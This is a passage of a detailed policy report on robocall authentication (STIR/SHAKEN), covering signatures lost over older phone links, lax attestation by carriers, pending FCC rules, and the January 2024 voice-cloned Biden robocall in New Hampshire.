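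About two-thirds of US adults get a scam call at least once a week, according to a 2025 Pew survey that Murray and colleagues cite. The British figure was already far lower in January 2024, before Ofcom extended the blocking, so the gap between the two countries is weak evidence about which policy works better.

Ofcom exempted UK mobile numbers from the blocking of calls from abroad to avoid cutting off travellers, and now considers it very likely that scammers spoof these numbers in a significant number of calls. Other scammers use genuine UK numbers briefly and then discard them, for instance with racks of SIM cards known as SIM farms. From July 2027, Ofcom expects providers to withhold the number when a call from abroad shows a UK mobile number they can't verify. This may help only modestly, because 24% of people in Ofcom's survey said they were likely to answer a call from an unfamiliar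 UK mobile number, and 17% said the same of a withheld number.

### Attributing the changes without a control group

The US mandate covered the whole country, so there is no comparison group of similar Americans whose phone companies had no duty to sign calls. Comparing large providers with small ones, whose deadlines came one or two years later, could show a benefit even if recipients got just as many scam calls. A scammer whose provider began to sign could move to one that hadn't, and this displacement would lower the count at one company and raise it at the other.

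Other measures also overlap with the mandate, so even a sharp fall in robocalls during 2027 would have several possible explanations. In August 2025, while the FCC was cutting off providers, state attorneys general sent warning letters to 37 more. *Fed up with robocalls?* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the FCC voted in November 2026 to bar several Chinese telecom firms from direct access to US phone numbers.

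Because robocall totals stayed flat, signing can't have caused a large and lasting drop unless volume would otherwise have risen steeply. A steep rise is possible, because automated calls are cheap, but an earlier study by the North Carolina State group found a steady rate over 11 months before the mandate. The evidence above is compatible with a modest benefit or none. The loss figures are weaker evidence still, since they depend on how persuasive scammers are as well as on how many people they reach.

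The FCC is still looking for a way to measure whether phone companies' efforts reduce the number of illegal calls reaching their customers. In *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Robocall Scorecard* (2026), a September notice, it proposes rating the companies publicly. The FCC treats signing calls as something a company does, separate from the results for customers, and asks the public which data could show those results. The mobile operator Three UK had raised the same problem before Ofcom made its decision. It wanted Ofcom to first measure what existing blocking achieved, as a baseline for estimating what authentication added.

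## Calls whose signatures never reach the recipient

In one regular count of US calls, only about half reach the recipient's phone company with a signature. The others either never had one or lost it on the way. A single link of older equipment is enough to remove a signature.

### How one older link removes the signature

STIR/SHAKEN needs SIP, but older equipment, known as TDM (time-division multiplexing), mostly uses SS7. In the earlier example of the dentist's call from Washington to Denver, two companies in the middle might still connect over a TDM line.

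The Washington provider signs the call and sends the INVITE, with the PASSporT in its Identity header, to the next company. At the TDM line, a gateway converts the INVITE into an SS7 message. That message has fields for the calling and dialled numbers but normally none for the Identity header, so the gateway leaves the header out. At the far end, another gateway converts the SS7 message back into an INVITE. It can copy the numbers, but it can't recreate the signature, because only the Washington provider has the private key. The Denver provider receives an INVITE that shows the dentist's number without any proof. Neither the dentist nor the patient notices, because the conversation sounds the same.

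Nobody in this chain has broken a rule. The FCC requires the originating provider to sign the call, but to pass the signature on only as far as feasible. The duty to sign calls that arrive unsigned applies only to the first intermediate provider after the originating one. Companies further along can formally choose between signing such calls and cooperating with traceback. Every provider now has to cooperate with traceback, so these companies can decline to sign, as the FCC acknowledged in May 2026. If one of them does sign, it can give the call only a C attestation, and the signature identifies that company instead of the dentist's provider.

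### How many calls arrive signed

TransNexus, a company that sells call-signing software, publishes monthly figures on the calls its customers receive from other phone companies. Its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2025* (2025) reported that 38.4% of these calls arrived signed. *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) reported 54.8%, the highest share the company had recorded.

Before it rose, the share of calls arriving with signatures had fallen from 49% in October 2024 to 38.0% in September 2025, according to TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from September 2025* (2025). Meanwhile, the number of companies authorized to sign calls grew, reaching a record 1,739 in August 2025. If more companies were signing but fewer signatures arrived, calls were most likely losing their signatures en route. TransNexus believes non-IP links were responsible.

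The recovery is harder to explain. TransNexus drew its 2025 figures from "well over a hundred" phone companies and its 2026 figures from "hundreds", so part of the rise may reflect a different set of customers. There is also an unexplained gap in the 2026 data, where the shares of calls with A, B and C attestations add up to 47.5%, about seven points less than the total for signed calls.

TNS, a call analytics company, found that 85% of the traffic between seven of the largest carriers was signed in 2025, against 17.5% of the traffic between smaller ones (TNS, 2026). Its report on the first half of 2026 gives about 85% for the top seven and about 20% for the rest (TNS, 2026). The TNS figures therefore changed little while the TransNexus figure rose by 16 points.

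Neither company has a random sample of American calls, and both sell remedies for the problem they measure. The TNS figures also leave out calls that stay within one carrier's network, where signatures don't have to pass through another network. Most importantly, a count of signatures on arrival can't distinguish calls that lost a signature from calls that nobody signed. The FCC used an earlier TransNexus figure to estimate that as many as 57.2% of calls that may have started with a signature arrive without one. This is an upper limit because it assumes that every call that arrived unsigned was originally signed.

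### Why small losses add up

A signature arrives only if every link on the route preserves it. If each of *n* links preserves it with probability *p*, independently of the others, the share that arrives is *pⁿ*. With four links at 90% each, that gives

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66.

About a third of the signatures disappear, although each link works nine times out of ten.

| Share of signatures each link preserves | Arriving after one link | After two links | After four links |
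|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 98% | 96% |
| 95% | 95% | 90% | 81% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% | 66% |
| 80% | 80% | 64% | 41% |

For 95% of signatures to survive four links, each link would have to preserve nearly 99% of them. The same formula shows how a modest change in the network could produce a large change in the TransNexus figures. If providers signed every call and every call crossed four links, arrival rates of 38.4% and 54.8% would correspond to links that preserve 79% and 86% of signatures. (A watermark in synthetic speech would face similar arithmetic if each round of audio compression could remove it.)

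Real links do not lose signatures independently. A rural exchange with only TDM equipment loses the signature on every call it handles, while a call between two large mobile carriers may cross one internet-based link and keep its signature. This would produce a split like the one TNS found, with most signatures arriving in one part of the network and few in the other.

### What a missing signature tells the recipient's provider

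The Denver provider can infer very little from a missing signature. The caller may be a scammer whose phone company ignored its duty to sign, or a dentist whose call passed over an old phone line. The call may also have come from abroad, or from a company with an exemption. All of these calls can arrive as the same kind of INVITE, with no Identity header.

The TransNexus data allow a rough estimate of how many such calls are robocalls. In August 2026 the company classed 3.2% of all calls as robocalls. Excluding calls with an A, B or C attestation, the rate is about 3.5%, barely above the average. A provider that blocked all the remaining calls would cut off more than 25 other calls for each robocall it stopped. This estimate assumes that the 3.2% figure covers unsigned calls as well as signed ones, which TransNexus doesn't make clear. If it covers only signed calls, the data give no rate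 for unsigned ones.

Tracebacks also suggest that many suspect calls are signed. ZipDX, a conferencing company that has campaigned against robocalls, told the FCC that the originating provider had signed the call in about 65% of tracebacks. Investigators choose which calls to trace, so this isn't a rate for all illegal calls. A rule against unsigned calls would still have missed most of the traced calls.

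The FCC says lost signatures lead phone companies further along the route to block legitimate calls or label them as spam. Companies that relay calls for deaf people, for instance through sign language interpreters, say some carriers already treat their calls as unsigned or threaten to. They argue that this makes calls from people with disabilities look untrustworthy.

In May 2026, the FCC proposed requiring intermediate and terminating providers to block calls that display a US number and reach them directly over SIP without a signature, with exceptions for emergency and other public safety calls. These providers would not have to block calls that reach them from a non-IP network, and gateway providers would not have to block unsigned calls from abroad.

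On its own, this rule would also catch the dentist's call, because a gateway had turned it back into an unsigned SIP call before it reached Denver. The FCC therefore also wants domestic intermediate providers to sign any call they receive over an older line and pass on over SIP. The Denver provider would then see a C-level attestation from the company just after the gap. With both rules in place, an unsigned SIP call would usually mean that somebody had failed to comply, and the FCC could reasonably treat it as suspect.

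A dishonest company could respond by connecting only over TDM, and the FCC asks how it might prevent that. ACA International, which represents debt collectors, and other groups claim that scammers already send calls over older links to remove the signature. In 2020 the FCC declined to ban companies from choosing an older link when an internet-based one was available, because it didn't want to interfere with routing so early. It now proposes such a ban, but only for intentional choices. Intent may be hard to prove, because many companies automatically route calls to whichever carrier charges least. ZipDX suggests that a provider accepting an unsigned call should record, in the token's "origid" field, which company handed the call over and whether it came by TDM or SIP. This would show investigators where the signature was lost, though it wouldn't restore it.

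### The exemptions that remain

Congress created the non-IP exemption in the TRACED Act, which requires the FCC to excuse the older parts of a network until a method of authenticating calls there is developed and "reasonably available". In the meantime, a company must either convert its network to IP or take part in industry efforts to develop such a method. Taking part is much cheaper than replacing equipment, and the exemption has no end date.

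The other exemptions matter less. Only nine companies have claimed the exemption for small providers that originate calls by satellite, and the FCC is asking whether to keep it. In a fuller review of the exemption for companies that can't obtain a signing credential, FCC staff found 338 filings, 3.2% of the database, that claimed it without adequate explanation. In 272 of these, companies reported instead that they didn't control the equipment needed to sign. The FCC proposes to repeal the credential exemption but intends to keep the one for companies without suitable equipment, because they have nowhere to install the signing software.

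### Sending the token by another route

Replacing the older equipment would solve the problem, but there are ways to get a token past it. ATIS has published three.

With in-band authentication, companies carry some of the token's information inside the older network's signalling. Each pair of directly connected companies has to agree on how to do this and trust each other's information. Space is limited, so some optional information accompanying a signature may not fit. GCI, an Alaskan carrier, told the FCC that the method wouldn't work in remote Alaska, where many rural exchanges don't have SS7.

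Out-of-band authentication sends the PASSporT over the internet while the call takes its usual route. The Washington provider would publish the PASSporT to a server known as a call placement service as it sent the call. A company on the far side of the TDM line would find the PASSporT using the calling and called numbers, then put it back into the INVITE. The Denver provider could then check the original signature.

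This method has two versions. In the one ATIS published in 2021, many servers share tokens with one another, so the two companies needn't use the same server. The other, approved in December 2024, requires the companies on either side of each older link to agree on a server. With this version, the token reaches the recipient's provider only if every company with such a link in the call's path uses it.

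Shared servers also create risks. ATIS warns that an attacker might reuse tokens, and that the calling patterns of every participating company could be visible on every server. Retrieving the token may also delay the call, and a call whose token arrives late can look unsigned. NTCA, which represents rural carriers, replied that the standard already deals with the privacy risk. Wabash Communications, a small phone company, reported in 2021 that it had used the out-of-band method for more than a year and that it worked "very well". TransNexus, which sells out-of-band software, knew of about 50 companies using the method when it wrote to the FCC around the start of 2023. These reports show that the method can work, but they show little about how it would perform with thousands of companies.

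### The proposal to close the gap

In April 2025 the FCC proposed to end the non-IP exemption. Companies would have two years from the rule's effective date to convert their networks to IP or adopt an approved method of authenticating calls on the non-IP parts. The FCC proposed to approve in-band authentication and the 2021 out-of-band standard, but said it knew too little about the newest version to decide.

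The FCC still described this proceeding as pending in May 2026 and does not appear to have adopted a final rule by early December 2026. Even if it adopted one that month, companies would have until about the end of 2028 to comply.

The FCC can approve a method only if it finds the method "effective". Under the proposal, a method would qualify if it authenticates calls as its standard describes when companies apply it properly, even if it doesn't reduce spoofing or fraud. That may be a sensible reading of the statute, but a finding of effectiveness would then not measure how many scam calls the method stops.

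Estimates of the cost vary widely. TelcoBridges, which sells the gateway devices that some companies would need, priced them at roughly $1,000 to $40,000 each, and TransNexus said they started at about $7,000. USTelecom, a trade group for phone and broadband companies, said that one member might have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars because it might need new equipment or lines at virtually every older switch. These figures may all be right, since a small company with one switch needs far less than a national carrier with old equipment in many places, though sellers and buyers each have reason to quote figures that help their case.

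NCTA, the cable industry's trade group, argued that a mandate would backfire because companies that spent money on old equipment would have less incentive to replace it. The objection has some merit, since the equipment would have a limited life. But companies could also comply with the proposed rule by completing the move to IP, and the present exemption lets them put off spending on either.

The FCC's case for the benefits of closing the non-IP gap is weak. It cites an estimate that robocalls cost the country $13.5 billion in 2020 through wasted time, nuisance and fraud, and asserts that closing the gap would account for "some large portion" of any savings. In the same notice, it asks the public how many robocalls start on or pass through non-IP networks, a number it would need to support that claim. Robocall totals also stayed roughly flat while most of the industry began signing calls.

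Most of the benefit may come only when nearly all signatures reach the recipient. Delivering 55% of signatures instead of 40% wouldn't let providers block unsigned calls, because too many legitimate calls would still arrive unsigned. At 99%, a provider might be able to block them, and a scammer would then have to find a company willing to sign. The modest results of partial coverage therefore don't prove that full coverage would disappoint, but they give little reason to expect much from the next few percentage points.

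### Who pays and who benefits

A phone company that replaces an old link pays the whole cost, but most of the benefit may go to other companies' customers. If the Washington provider upgrades its outgoing connection, the patient in Denver, who is another company's customer, gets better protection from spoofing. An intermediate provider may have no customers at either end of the call. The Denver provider could protect its own customers by upgrading its incoming connections, but this would preserve only the signatures that had survived the earlier links.

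In the four-link example, if one company raised its own link from 90% to 100%, the share of signatures that arrive would rise from 66% to 73%. The other three links together would still lose more than a quarter of the signatures. Each company therefore has a reason to wait for the others, even if all would be better off after a joint upgrade.

When a carrier upgrades, its customers' calls are less likely to be mislabeled as spam, and the FCC expects all-IP networks to cost less to run. Those gains may not justify the expense for a small carrier with working equipment and little spare money. TNS said the obstacles were fading for smaller carriers, but it had just launched a service to help them convert.

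Payments between carriers can also make waiting more attractive. The FCC says the rules on intercarrier compensation, under which one phone company pays another for handling certain calls, may encourage companies to keep their TDM networks. It has proposed to phase out the rules it finds outdated. The International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank, makes the same criticism of the rules. It also supports an October 2025 FCC proposal to end, by 31 December 2028, special duties on established local phone companies to connect with competitors, which is meant to speed the move to IP.

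Ending the reward for keeping old equipment doesn't pay for its replacement. Rural carriers have told the FCC that they support the change but can't bear a disproportionate share of the cost while larger carriers benefit, according to Law360's *Rural Telecom Providers Worried Over IP Transition Costs*. They have an interest in saying so, but the TNS figures partly support them. The largest carriers already receive signatures on most calls from one another, so much of their remaining benefit depends on upgrades that smaller companies would have to buy.

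## Scam calls signed with the highest attestation

A call can be unwanted even when its signature survives the whole route. Prasad and colleagues recorded the attestation level of each call to their two honeypots, which are sets of bait phone numbers. The commercial honeypot received 948,775 unsolicited calls between 1 January and 23 May 2024. The largest group, 44.3%, carried an A, which means that a phone company vouched for both its customer and the customer's right to use the number. At the university honeypot, 51.2% of calls carried an A.

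| Attestation | Commercial honeypot, calls | Commercial honeypot, share | University honeypot in 2024, share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 420,639 | 44.3% | 51.2% |
| B | 121,026 | 12.8% | about 14% |
| C | 232,344 | 24.5% | about 14% |
| Unsigned | 174,766 | 18.4% | 20.7% |

The study's totals imply that about 28% of the university honeypot's calls carried an A-level attestation between November 2021 and the end of 2023, so the share nearly doubled in 2024.

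These percentages don't measure false signatures. Some unsolicited calls are wrong numbers or lawful telemarketing, and a telemarketer calling from its own number deserves an A. Many unsolicited calls contain no speech, and only 36% of the commercial honeypot's recordings had enough audio to analyse. The researchers could read the A on each call but couldn't see what the signer knew.

### Spoofed bank numbers and invalid numbers

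Two figures in the FCC's *Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), the May notice on call authentication, come closer to a count of false signatures. One is from the American Bankers Association, which analysed 12,900 calls that illegally displayed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and found that more than half carried an A or B attestation.

The bankers' figure combines A and B attestations, which should have been reported separately. An A on one of these calls is false because the scammer had no right to use the bank's number, but a B may well be true because it covers only the customer's identity. The combined figure shows that companies claiming to know their customers let many spoofed calls onto the network, but not how many of those companies lied about the caller's right to use the number.

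TNS, a call analytics company, reported on calls that displayed invalid numbers in the first half of 2025. Certain top-tier carriers gave an A attestation to around 8% of these calls, and carriers outside the top tier gave one to 57%. Nobody can have a right to an invalid number, so all of those attestations were wrong. Some of the calls may have been harmless, because a badly configured office switchboard can also send an invalid number. But checking that a number is valid is about the easiest test a signer could apply.

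A scam call can receive an A attestation in three ways. The signer may knowingly attest to something false, it may mistakenly vouch for a number it can't check, or the scammer may have the right to use the number. The recipient's phone company sees the same A in each case.

### Signers who attest falsely

In a false attestation, the signer knows the caller has no right to the number or doesn't care enough to find out. Lingo Telecom gave A-level attestation, the highest level, to 3,978 spoofed calls carrying a fake Joe Biden voice after accepting its customer's general assurance about the numbers.

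ZipDX, a conferencing company that campaigns against robocalls, gave the FCC evidence that some providers deliberately sign calls with a lower attestation than they should, to attract less scrutiny. A C attestation suggests that the call came from elsewhere, so a provider that serves scammers directly can use it to pose as a gateway.

A small group of companies seems to carry most of this traffic. Of the illegal calls ZipDX analysed, 25 carriers accounted for 80% and 45 for 90%. This should make enforcement easier, although a company that loses its access can return under another name. The Industry Traceback Group, the clearing house for traceback requests, has found groups of providers that appear to be a single business operating under different names.

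### Signers who can't know

The FCC describes two situations in which the signer lacks the information it needs, and calls the problem a "knowledge gap".

A signer can give a scam call an A by honest mistake in the case described earlier, where a customer gets its number from one phone company and places its calls through another. The signer should normally give these calls a B, but the customer may be honest and may complain that a B makes its calls look suspicious. A signer might believe the same complaint from a customer who is lying, and give an A.

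The other gap involves resellers. A signer can give an A to calls from a block of numbers it assigned to a reseller, even if it doesn't know who is calling. Both gaps can affect the same call, and the FCC believes that scammers use them to hide their identity from the signer.

It is unclear how many improper attestations are honest mistakes, and the FCC doesn't seem to have decided. It calls a lack of specific rules the "primary cause" of improper attestations in one paragraph of the notice, and the presence of bad providers the "main driver" in the next. The answer affects the remedy, because clearer rules would help a confused signer but not a dishonest one.

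### Scammers who rent real numbers

A scammer can get a correct A attestation by becoming a phone company's customer. He opens an account, perhaps in the name of a business he has registered, rents some numbers with local area codes, and places his calls through the same company. The calls meet all three conditions for an A: the company puts them on the network, can identify its customer from the account, and assigned the numbers itself.

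The caller has a right to every number he displays, so this isn't spoofing. An A attestation in effect means that the number hasn't been spoofed, which is true here. The National Consumer Law Center (2026), a consumer advocacy group, describes such caller ID as "technically accurate but misleading". The recipient sees a local number and a valid signature but may still be talking to a fraudster abroad.

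Scammers can also replace a rented number once call-blocking apps start to label it as spam, a practice known as number cycling. The FCC proposed new rules on phone numbers in March 2026, and INCOMPAS (2026), the trade association for competing telecom companies, has argued against limits on cycling and on the resale of numbers. It says such limits would disrupt wholesale arrangements that help competition. The objection is reasonable because many lawful businesses get their numbers through resellers, but scammers get theirs from the same market.

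The available figures don't show how A-signed scam calls divide among false attestations, knowledge gaps and rented numbers. The breakdown matters because a stricter test for an A could address the first two but wouldn't stop calls from rented numbers. If signers applied such a test, renting numbers would be the obvious way for scammers to keep getting an A.

### What an A is still worth

A-signed calls are still less likely than others to be robocalls. In August 2026, TransNexus classed 1.6% of A-signed calls as robocalls, against 3.8% of B-signed calls and 7.8% of C-signed calls.

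Given the number of calls at each level, this fits the large share of A-level calls in the honeypots. The last column below is the product of TransNexus's percentages.

| Attestation | Share of all calls received | Robocalls among them | Robocalls per 10,000 calls received |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33.8% | 1.6% | 54 |
| B | 5.7% | 3.8% | 22 |
| C | 8.0% | 7.8% | 62 |

Any particular A-signed call is fairly safe, but A's are so common that they account for about 39% of the signed robocalls in the table. Someone who looks only at robocalls will see many A's and may wrongly conclude that the attestation level means nothing.

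Still, the attestation level is of limited use. A terminating provider can let a C count against a call, but it can't block the call on that basis, because about 92% of C-signed calls aren't robocalls. It can't let A-signed calls through unchecked either. TransNexus's comparison also counts robocalls, some of which are lawful, and might miss live scammers who dial by hand. And if the software that identifies robocalls treats a low attestation as a warning sign, that accounts for part of the gap between A and C.

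The worst signers also differ from the average. TransNexus ranks companies by the percentage of their signed calls that it identifies as robocalls. The ten with the highest percentages gave an A to 71% of the calls they signed in August 2026 and a C to 27%. TransUnion, a credit bureau that also sells call analytics, had earlier told the FCC that 89.4% of calls from a similar group carried an A.

The recipient's provider learns almost nothing about the number from an A attestation signed by one of these companies. But the signature also identifies the company, which is probably more useful than the attestation level. A provider that distrusted all ten would be using reputation as STIR/SHAKEN's designers intended.

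### Why signers were lax

Numeracle, which sells caller identity services, told the FCC that originating carriers are paid for "traffic volume, not traffic integrity". ZipDX said that some companies with signing credentials accept any customer who pays the bill. Both firms have their own reasons for criticising carriers, but the FCC largely agrees. It believes that some providers skip even the most basic checks on the companies whose calls they accept because they want the revenue.

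Giving a call a higher attestation than it merits costs the signer nothing and may help its customer's calls get through. If an A is false, the victims are usually another company's customers. A careful signer has to pay for checks and may lose business to a competitor that gives out A's freely. The FCC is also worried about "pay-for-attestation", in which a provider tells customers to buy another product to get a higher level, and has asked for evidence of how common this is.

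The standard lets each provider set its own policy for deciding whether a customer has the right to use a number, so a provider that never checks can at least argue that its policy didn't require it to. The bankers' association says its research found that originating providers don't currently verify the caller's legal right to the number before giving an A attestation, though that claim is too broad to be true of every provider.

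A bad reputation penalizes a provider only if other companies refuse its calls, and those companies are also paid to carry traffic. The National Consumer Law Center gave the FCC the example of SK Teleco, a provider whose scam robocalls led to numerous tracebacks. Companies further along the route knew about the tracebacks and kept accepting its calls.

### Credentials revoked over fees and paperwork

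The Governance Authority can impose a harsher penalty by revoking the token that a company needs for its signing certificate. Under the STI-GA's *SPC token Revocation Policy* (2026), participants agree not to give a call an attestation level unless it meets the criteria for that level. The Policy Administrator may revoke a token "immediately upon indication" of a breach.

The STI-GA's annual report for 2025 lists 99 companies that lost their tokens because they hadn't paid their fees; 40 later paid and got them back. Another 99 lost theirs because they hadn't supplied the revenue data used to calculate the fees, and 20 of those were reinstated by the end of the year. Seven more faced revocation after the FCC deleted their entries from the Robocall Mitigation Database. The report mentions no revocation for false attestation.

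According to the FCC, the Governance Authority told agency staff that it had never permanently revoked a token on its own initiative for any reason except unpaid fees or missing revenue data. It has also revoked tokens after FCC enforcement actions. When it pursued some providers over complaints about improper attestations, they corrected the problem, either before losing their tokens or afterwards, in which case they were reinstated.

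The Authority disputes the FCC's portrayal of it. Five days before the FCC voted on the notice, the Authority's board asked it to delete "incorrect statements" about revocation from the draft, according to a letter from ATIS (2026). The adopted notice cites this letter when it describes the exceptions above.

Getting a provider to correct its behaviour helps, and may be better for its honest customers than cutting it off. But if the usual consequence of a false A-level attestation is a request to stop, a company has little reason to be careful before anyone complains. Even revocation doesn't always work immediately; the Industry Traceback Group reported that a small number of providers kept signing calls after their certificates were revoked.

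### What the FCC proposed in 2026

Existing rules require phone companies to know their customers and the companies that send them calls, but mostly let the phone companies decide how. In spring 2026 the FCC proposed to specify what they must do.

The know-your-customer proposal, adopted in April, concerns the people and businesses that place calls. Bode (2026), a writer for the technology site Techdirt, quotes it as requiring providers to collect at least a name, physical address, government identification number and alternative phone number from each new or renewing customer. Of the proposals, this one bears most directly on rented numbers, because the only problem with a call from a rented number is who is making it.

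The May notice concerns upstream providers, the companies from which a provider receives calls. The FCC adopted it by 3 votes to 0, as the ABA Banking Journal (2026) reports. The current rule requires reasonable steps against a "high volume" of illegal traffic. The new one would require effective measures against any illegal calls, and would set out five kinds of check:

- **Collecting information:** the upstream company's real street address, its finances, and everyone who owns 10% or more of it.
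- **Reviewing compliance:** its database filing, its signing token and any past FCC action against it.
- **Verifying the answers:** a conversation with one of its owners or managers, and a look at its website for signs of fakery such as AI-generated staff photos.
- **Monitoring its calls:** continuing analysis for illegal calls and improper attestations.
- **Acting on the results:** refusing or ending service when the evidence gives reasonable grounds.

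Providers would also have to compare each applicant with their other upstream companies, past and present, to spot a banned firm that has come back under a new name. The FCC argues that checks this detailed are practical when the applicant is a phone company, although they might not be for ordinary customers. Its database listed 10,872 providers in April 2026, while Americans had 471 million retail phone connections in mid-2024.

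Besides codifying the attestation levels and narrowing the test for an A, as described earlier, the FCC would make signers complete the required checks on a customer before giving an A or a B. It would also forbid providers from deliberately setting a level too high or too low, or from selling one.

The Governance Authority would have to vet applicants much as providers vet their upstream companies. It would also have to act on information from traceback investigators and analytics firms without waiting for a formal complaint. The FCC asks whether ten business days is long enough to review evidence and act, and whether the Authority should suspend a token immediately in egregious cases, since a provider can send a great many calls in that time.

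### Objections to the proposals

Bankers support the stricter levels, but much of the telecom industry objects. The most serious objection to the know-your-customer plan comes from INCOMPAS (2026), which told the FCC in June that bad actors already satisfy such checks. It wants the FCC to treat the checks as one layer among several, alongside monitoring of the calls themselves. This seems right, because a registered company and a valid identity document show who opened an account but not what the customer will say on the phone. Better records would still help investigators afterwards, provided the identity was real.

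Privacy advocates object to the same plan for a different reason. Bode reports that 16 groups warned against it in August and argues that the plan would crack down on anonymous prepaid phones and aid government surveillance. If INCOMPAS is right that scammers can already pass these checks, much of the burden would fall on honest people who have good reasons to stay anonymous.

The STI-GA (2026) opposes detailed vetting rules and doesn't want to make "speculative judgments" about whether a company may break the rules in future. It would continue to enforce its own policies and leave wider robocall enforcement to the FCC and the police. Predicting misconduct is hard, and a wrong guess could shut an honest company out of the phone network. But the STI-GA's policies already forbid false attestations, so this objection doesn't justify leniency toward companies that have made them.

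The IP-NNI Task Force, which wrote the SHAKEN standards, has a narrower concern. *Comments of the Joint IP Network-to-Network Task Force* (2026) asks the FCC not to add attestation requirements unrelated to identifying the caller or the upstream provider. The concern is understandable, because if an A also depended on several other kinds of compliance, the recipient's provider couldn't tell whether a lower level meant that the signer doubted the number or only that some paperwork was missing.

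Others complain about the amount of rulemaking. The VON Coalition (2026), which represents internet calling companies and has a seat on the Governance Authority's board, counted at least eight pending robocall proceedings, many with overlapping definitions.

### Where things stood in December 2026

The May notice appeared in the Federal Register on 9 July 2026, and the main comments followed in August. The FCC does not appear to have adopted final rules on customer checks, upstream checks or attestation levels by early December. Under its timetable, the upstream rules would take effect at least 12 months after a final order is published, and providers would then have six months to review the companies they already deal with. Even if the order were published in December, some of those companies would go unchecked until mid-2028.

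The FCC has continued to act against particular companies, but neither of the following actions changes what a signer must know before giving a call an A attestation. *FCC blocks eight providers for robocall traceback violations* (Telecompaper, 2026) reports that the eight had failed to answer repeated traceback requests, and that other companies had two days from 13 November to stop accepting their calls. *FCC bans Chinese firms from direct access to US phone numbers* (Mack, 2026) reports that the vote against Chinese telecom firms, mentioned earlier, followed on 19 November and covered China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom.

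## The fake Biden robocall in New Hampshire, January 2024

On the evening of Sunday 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's Democratic presidential primary, thousands of voters got a call from what sounded like President Joe Biden. The voice told them to "save your vote for the November election", implying that voting in the primary would stop them from voting in November. The voice was a clone, and the caller ID showed the number of someone who knew nothing about the calls. Lingo Telecom, the phone company that put 3,978 of the calls on the network, signed each of those with an A-level attestation. Investigators later obtained emails, texts and call records that document the scheme almost hour by hour.

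### From a script to 9,581 calls

Steve Kramer, a political consultant, organised the calls. According to CyberScoop, the campaign of Dean Phillips, a rival of Biden's for the nomination, was paying him at the time, though Kramer said the campaign knew nothing about the calls.

According to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) against Kramer, he emailed a script to an acquaintance, a New Orleans magician, on Saturday morning. About 75 minutes later, the magician had two versions of the recording ready. He used voice-cloning software from the start-up ElevenLabs, and Kramer's father paid him $150. Kramer had put the word "malarkey" in the script because Biden is known for using it.

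He wanted the calls to display a number with a New Hampshire area code, because people are more likely to answer a local call. He also wanted the number to belong to someone connected with the campaign to write in Biden's name, which wasn't on the ballot. He found the treasurer of a committee behind that campaign, a former chair of the state Democratic Party, in federal election filings, and told the robocall firm to display the treasurer's mobile number.

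Voice Broadcasting placed the calls using equipment from Life Corporation, a company under the same ownership. Voice Broadcasting also added a sentence telling people to call the displayed number if they wanted no more calls. The first puzzled recipient called the operative at about 6:17 pm, two minutes after the start time Kramer had set. By 7:12 pm, Voice Broadcasting had made 9,581 calls.

The number of calls Lingo signed with an A attestation is usually given as 3,978, but that figure is uncertain. Shortly before the FCC announced a proposed fine, Lingo raised its count to 13,235, which is more than Life said it had made in total. The FCC had no time to check the new number and didn't use it to calculate the fine.

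### Why Lingo gave the calls an A

Lingo's customer was Life, which was working for Voice Broadcasting, which was working for Kramer. Another carrier served the operative's phone, so Lingo had no record of its own showing who could use the number and should have given the calls B-level attestation.

The FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2024) traced the A-level attestation to a one-page form dated 2 July 2021, two days after the signing mandate took effect. On the form, Life certified that it would identify its customers and that it had a "verified association" with the numbers it displayed. Lingo then gave all of Life's calls an A-level attestation, including those that showed other carriers' numbers. Lingo first told the FCC that a switch had "inadvertently" signed the calls at that level, but a month later it defended the attestation as company policy. The FCC said it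 remained unclear which explanation was accurate.

The policy had some support in the industry standard, which lists a business agreement as one way to establish a customer's right to a number. Lingo also pointed to its past research on Life and to 16 years of Life's traffic. The FCC answered that a blanket form left all the checking to the customer. That seems right, since a promise made in 2021 is no evidence about a number that Kramer picked in 2024. But Brendan Carr, an FCC commissioner, warned against "rulemaking through enforcement", meaning the FCC might punish Lingo under a standard it had never spelled out. His objection also had merit, because the FCC didn't propose a general rule against relying on such promises until May 2026.

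Terminating providers' blocking software takes the attestation level into account, and the FCC (2024) said that Lingo's A-level attestation made other providers less likely to detect the spoofing. Starks (2024), in *Statement of Commissioner Geoffrey Starks*, wrote that the attestation "smoothed the way" to voters. Neither gave figures for how terminating providers treated the calls. The displayed number was a private mobile number that probably had no history of spam complaints, and the calls ended within an hour, so a B-level attestation might well have got most of them through too.

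### Following the call and following the voice

The phone companies' records led to Kramer in 17 days, though he had told the magician that nobody could trace the calls because he had spoofed the number. Meanwhile, journalists and a security firm were separately working out where the voice came from.

| Date in 2024 | The call | The voice |
|---|---|---|
| 22 January | The operative reports the calls to the state attorney general | Bloomberg obtains a recording |
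| 25 January | | Pindrop, a voice-fraud detection company, attributes the voice to ElevenLabs' software |
| By 27 January | | ElevenLabs reportedly suspends the user's account |
| By 31 January | The Industry Traceback Group has identified Lingo and Life | |
| 6 February | The FCC orders Lingo to stop carrying illegal robocalls | |
| 7 February | Life, under subpoena, identifies Voice Broadcasting and Kramer | |
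| 23 February | | The magician says publicly that he made the recording for Kramer |

The telephone inquiry was ordinary traceback. The signatures may have helped, because even a false A identifies the company that signed it.

The audio was harder to trace. Bloomberg ran the recording through ElevenLabs' "speech classifier", a tool meant to recognise the company's output, and it gave a 2% likelihood that the audio was synthetic or came from ElevenLabs (Murphy, Metz and Bergen, 2024, *Biden audio deepfake spurs AI startup ElevenLabs—valued at $1.1 billion—to ban account*). A moderator on the company's support forum explained that the classifier needs the original file, and all anyone had was a recording of a phone call. PolitiFact later tried four detection tools on the attorney general's copy, and an expert it consulted advised against relying on any such tool.

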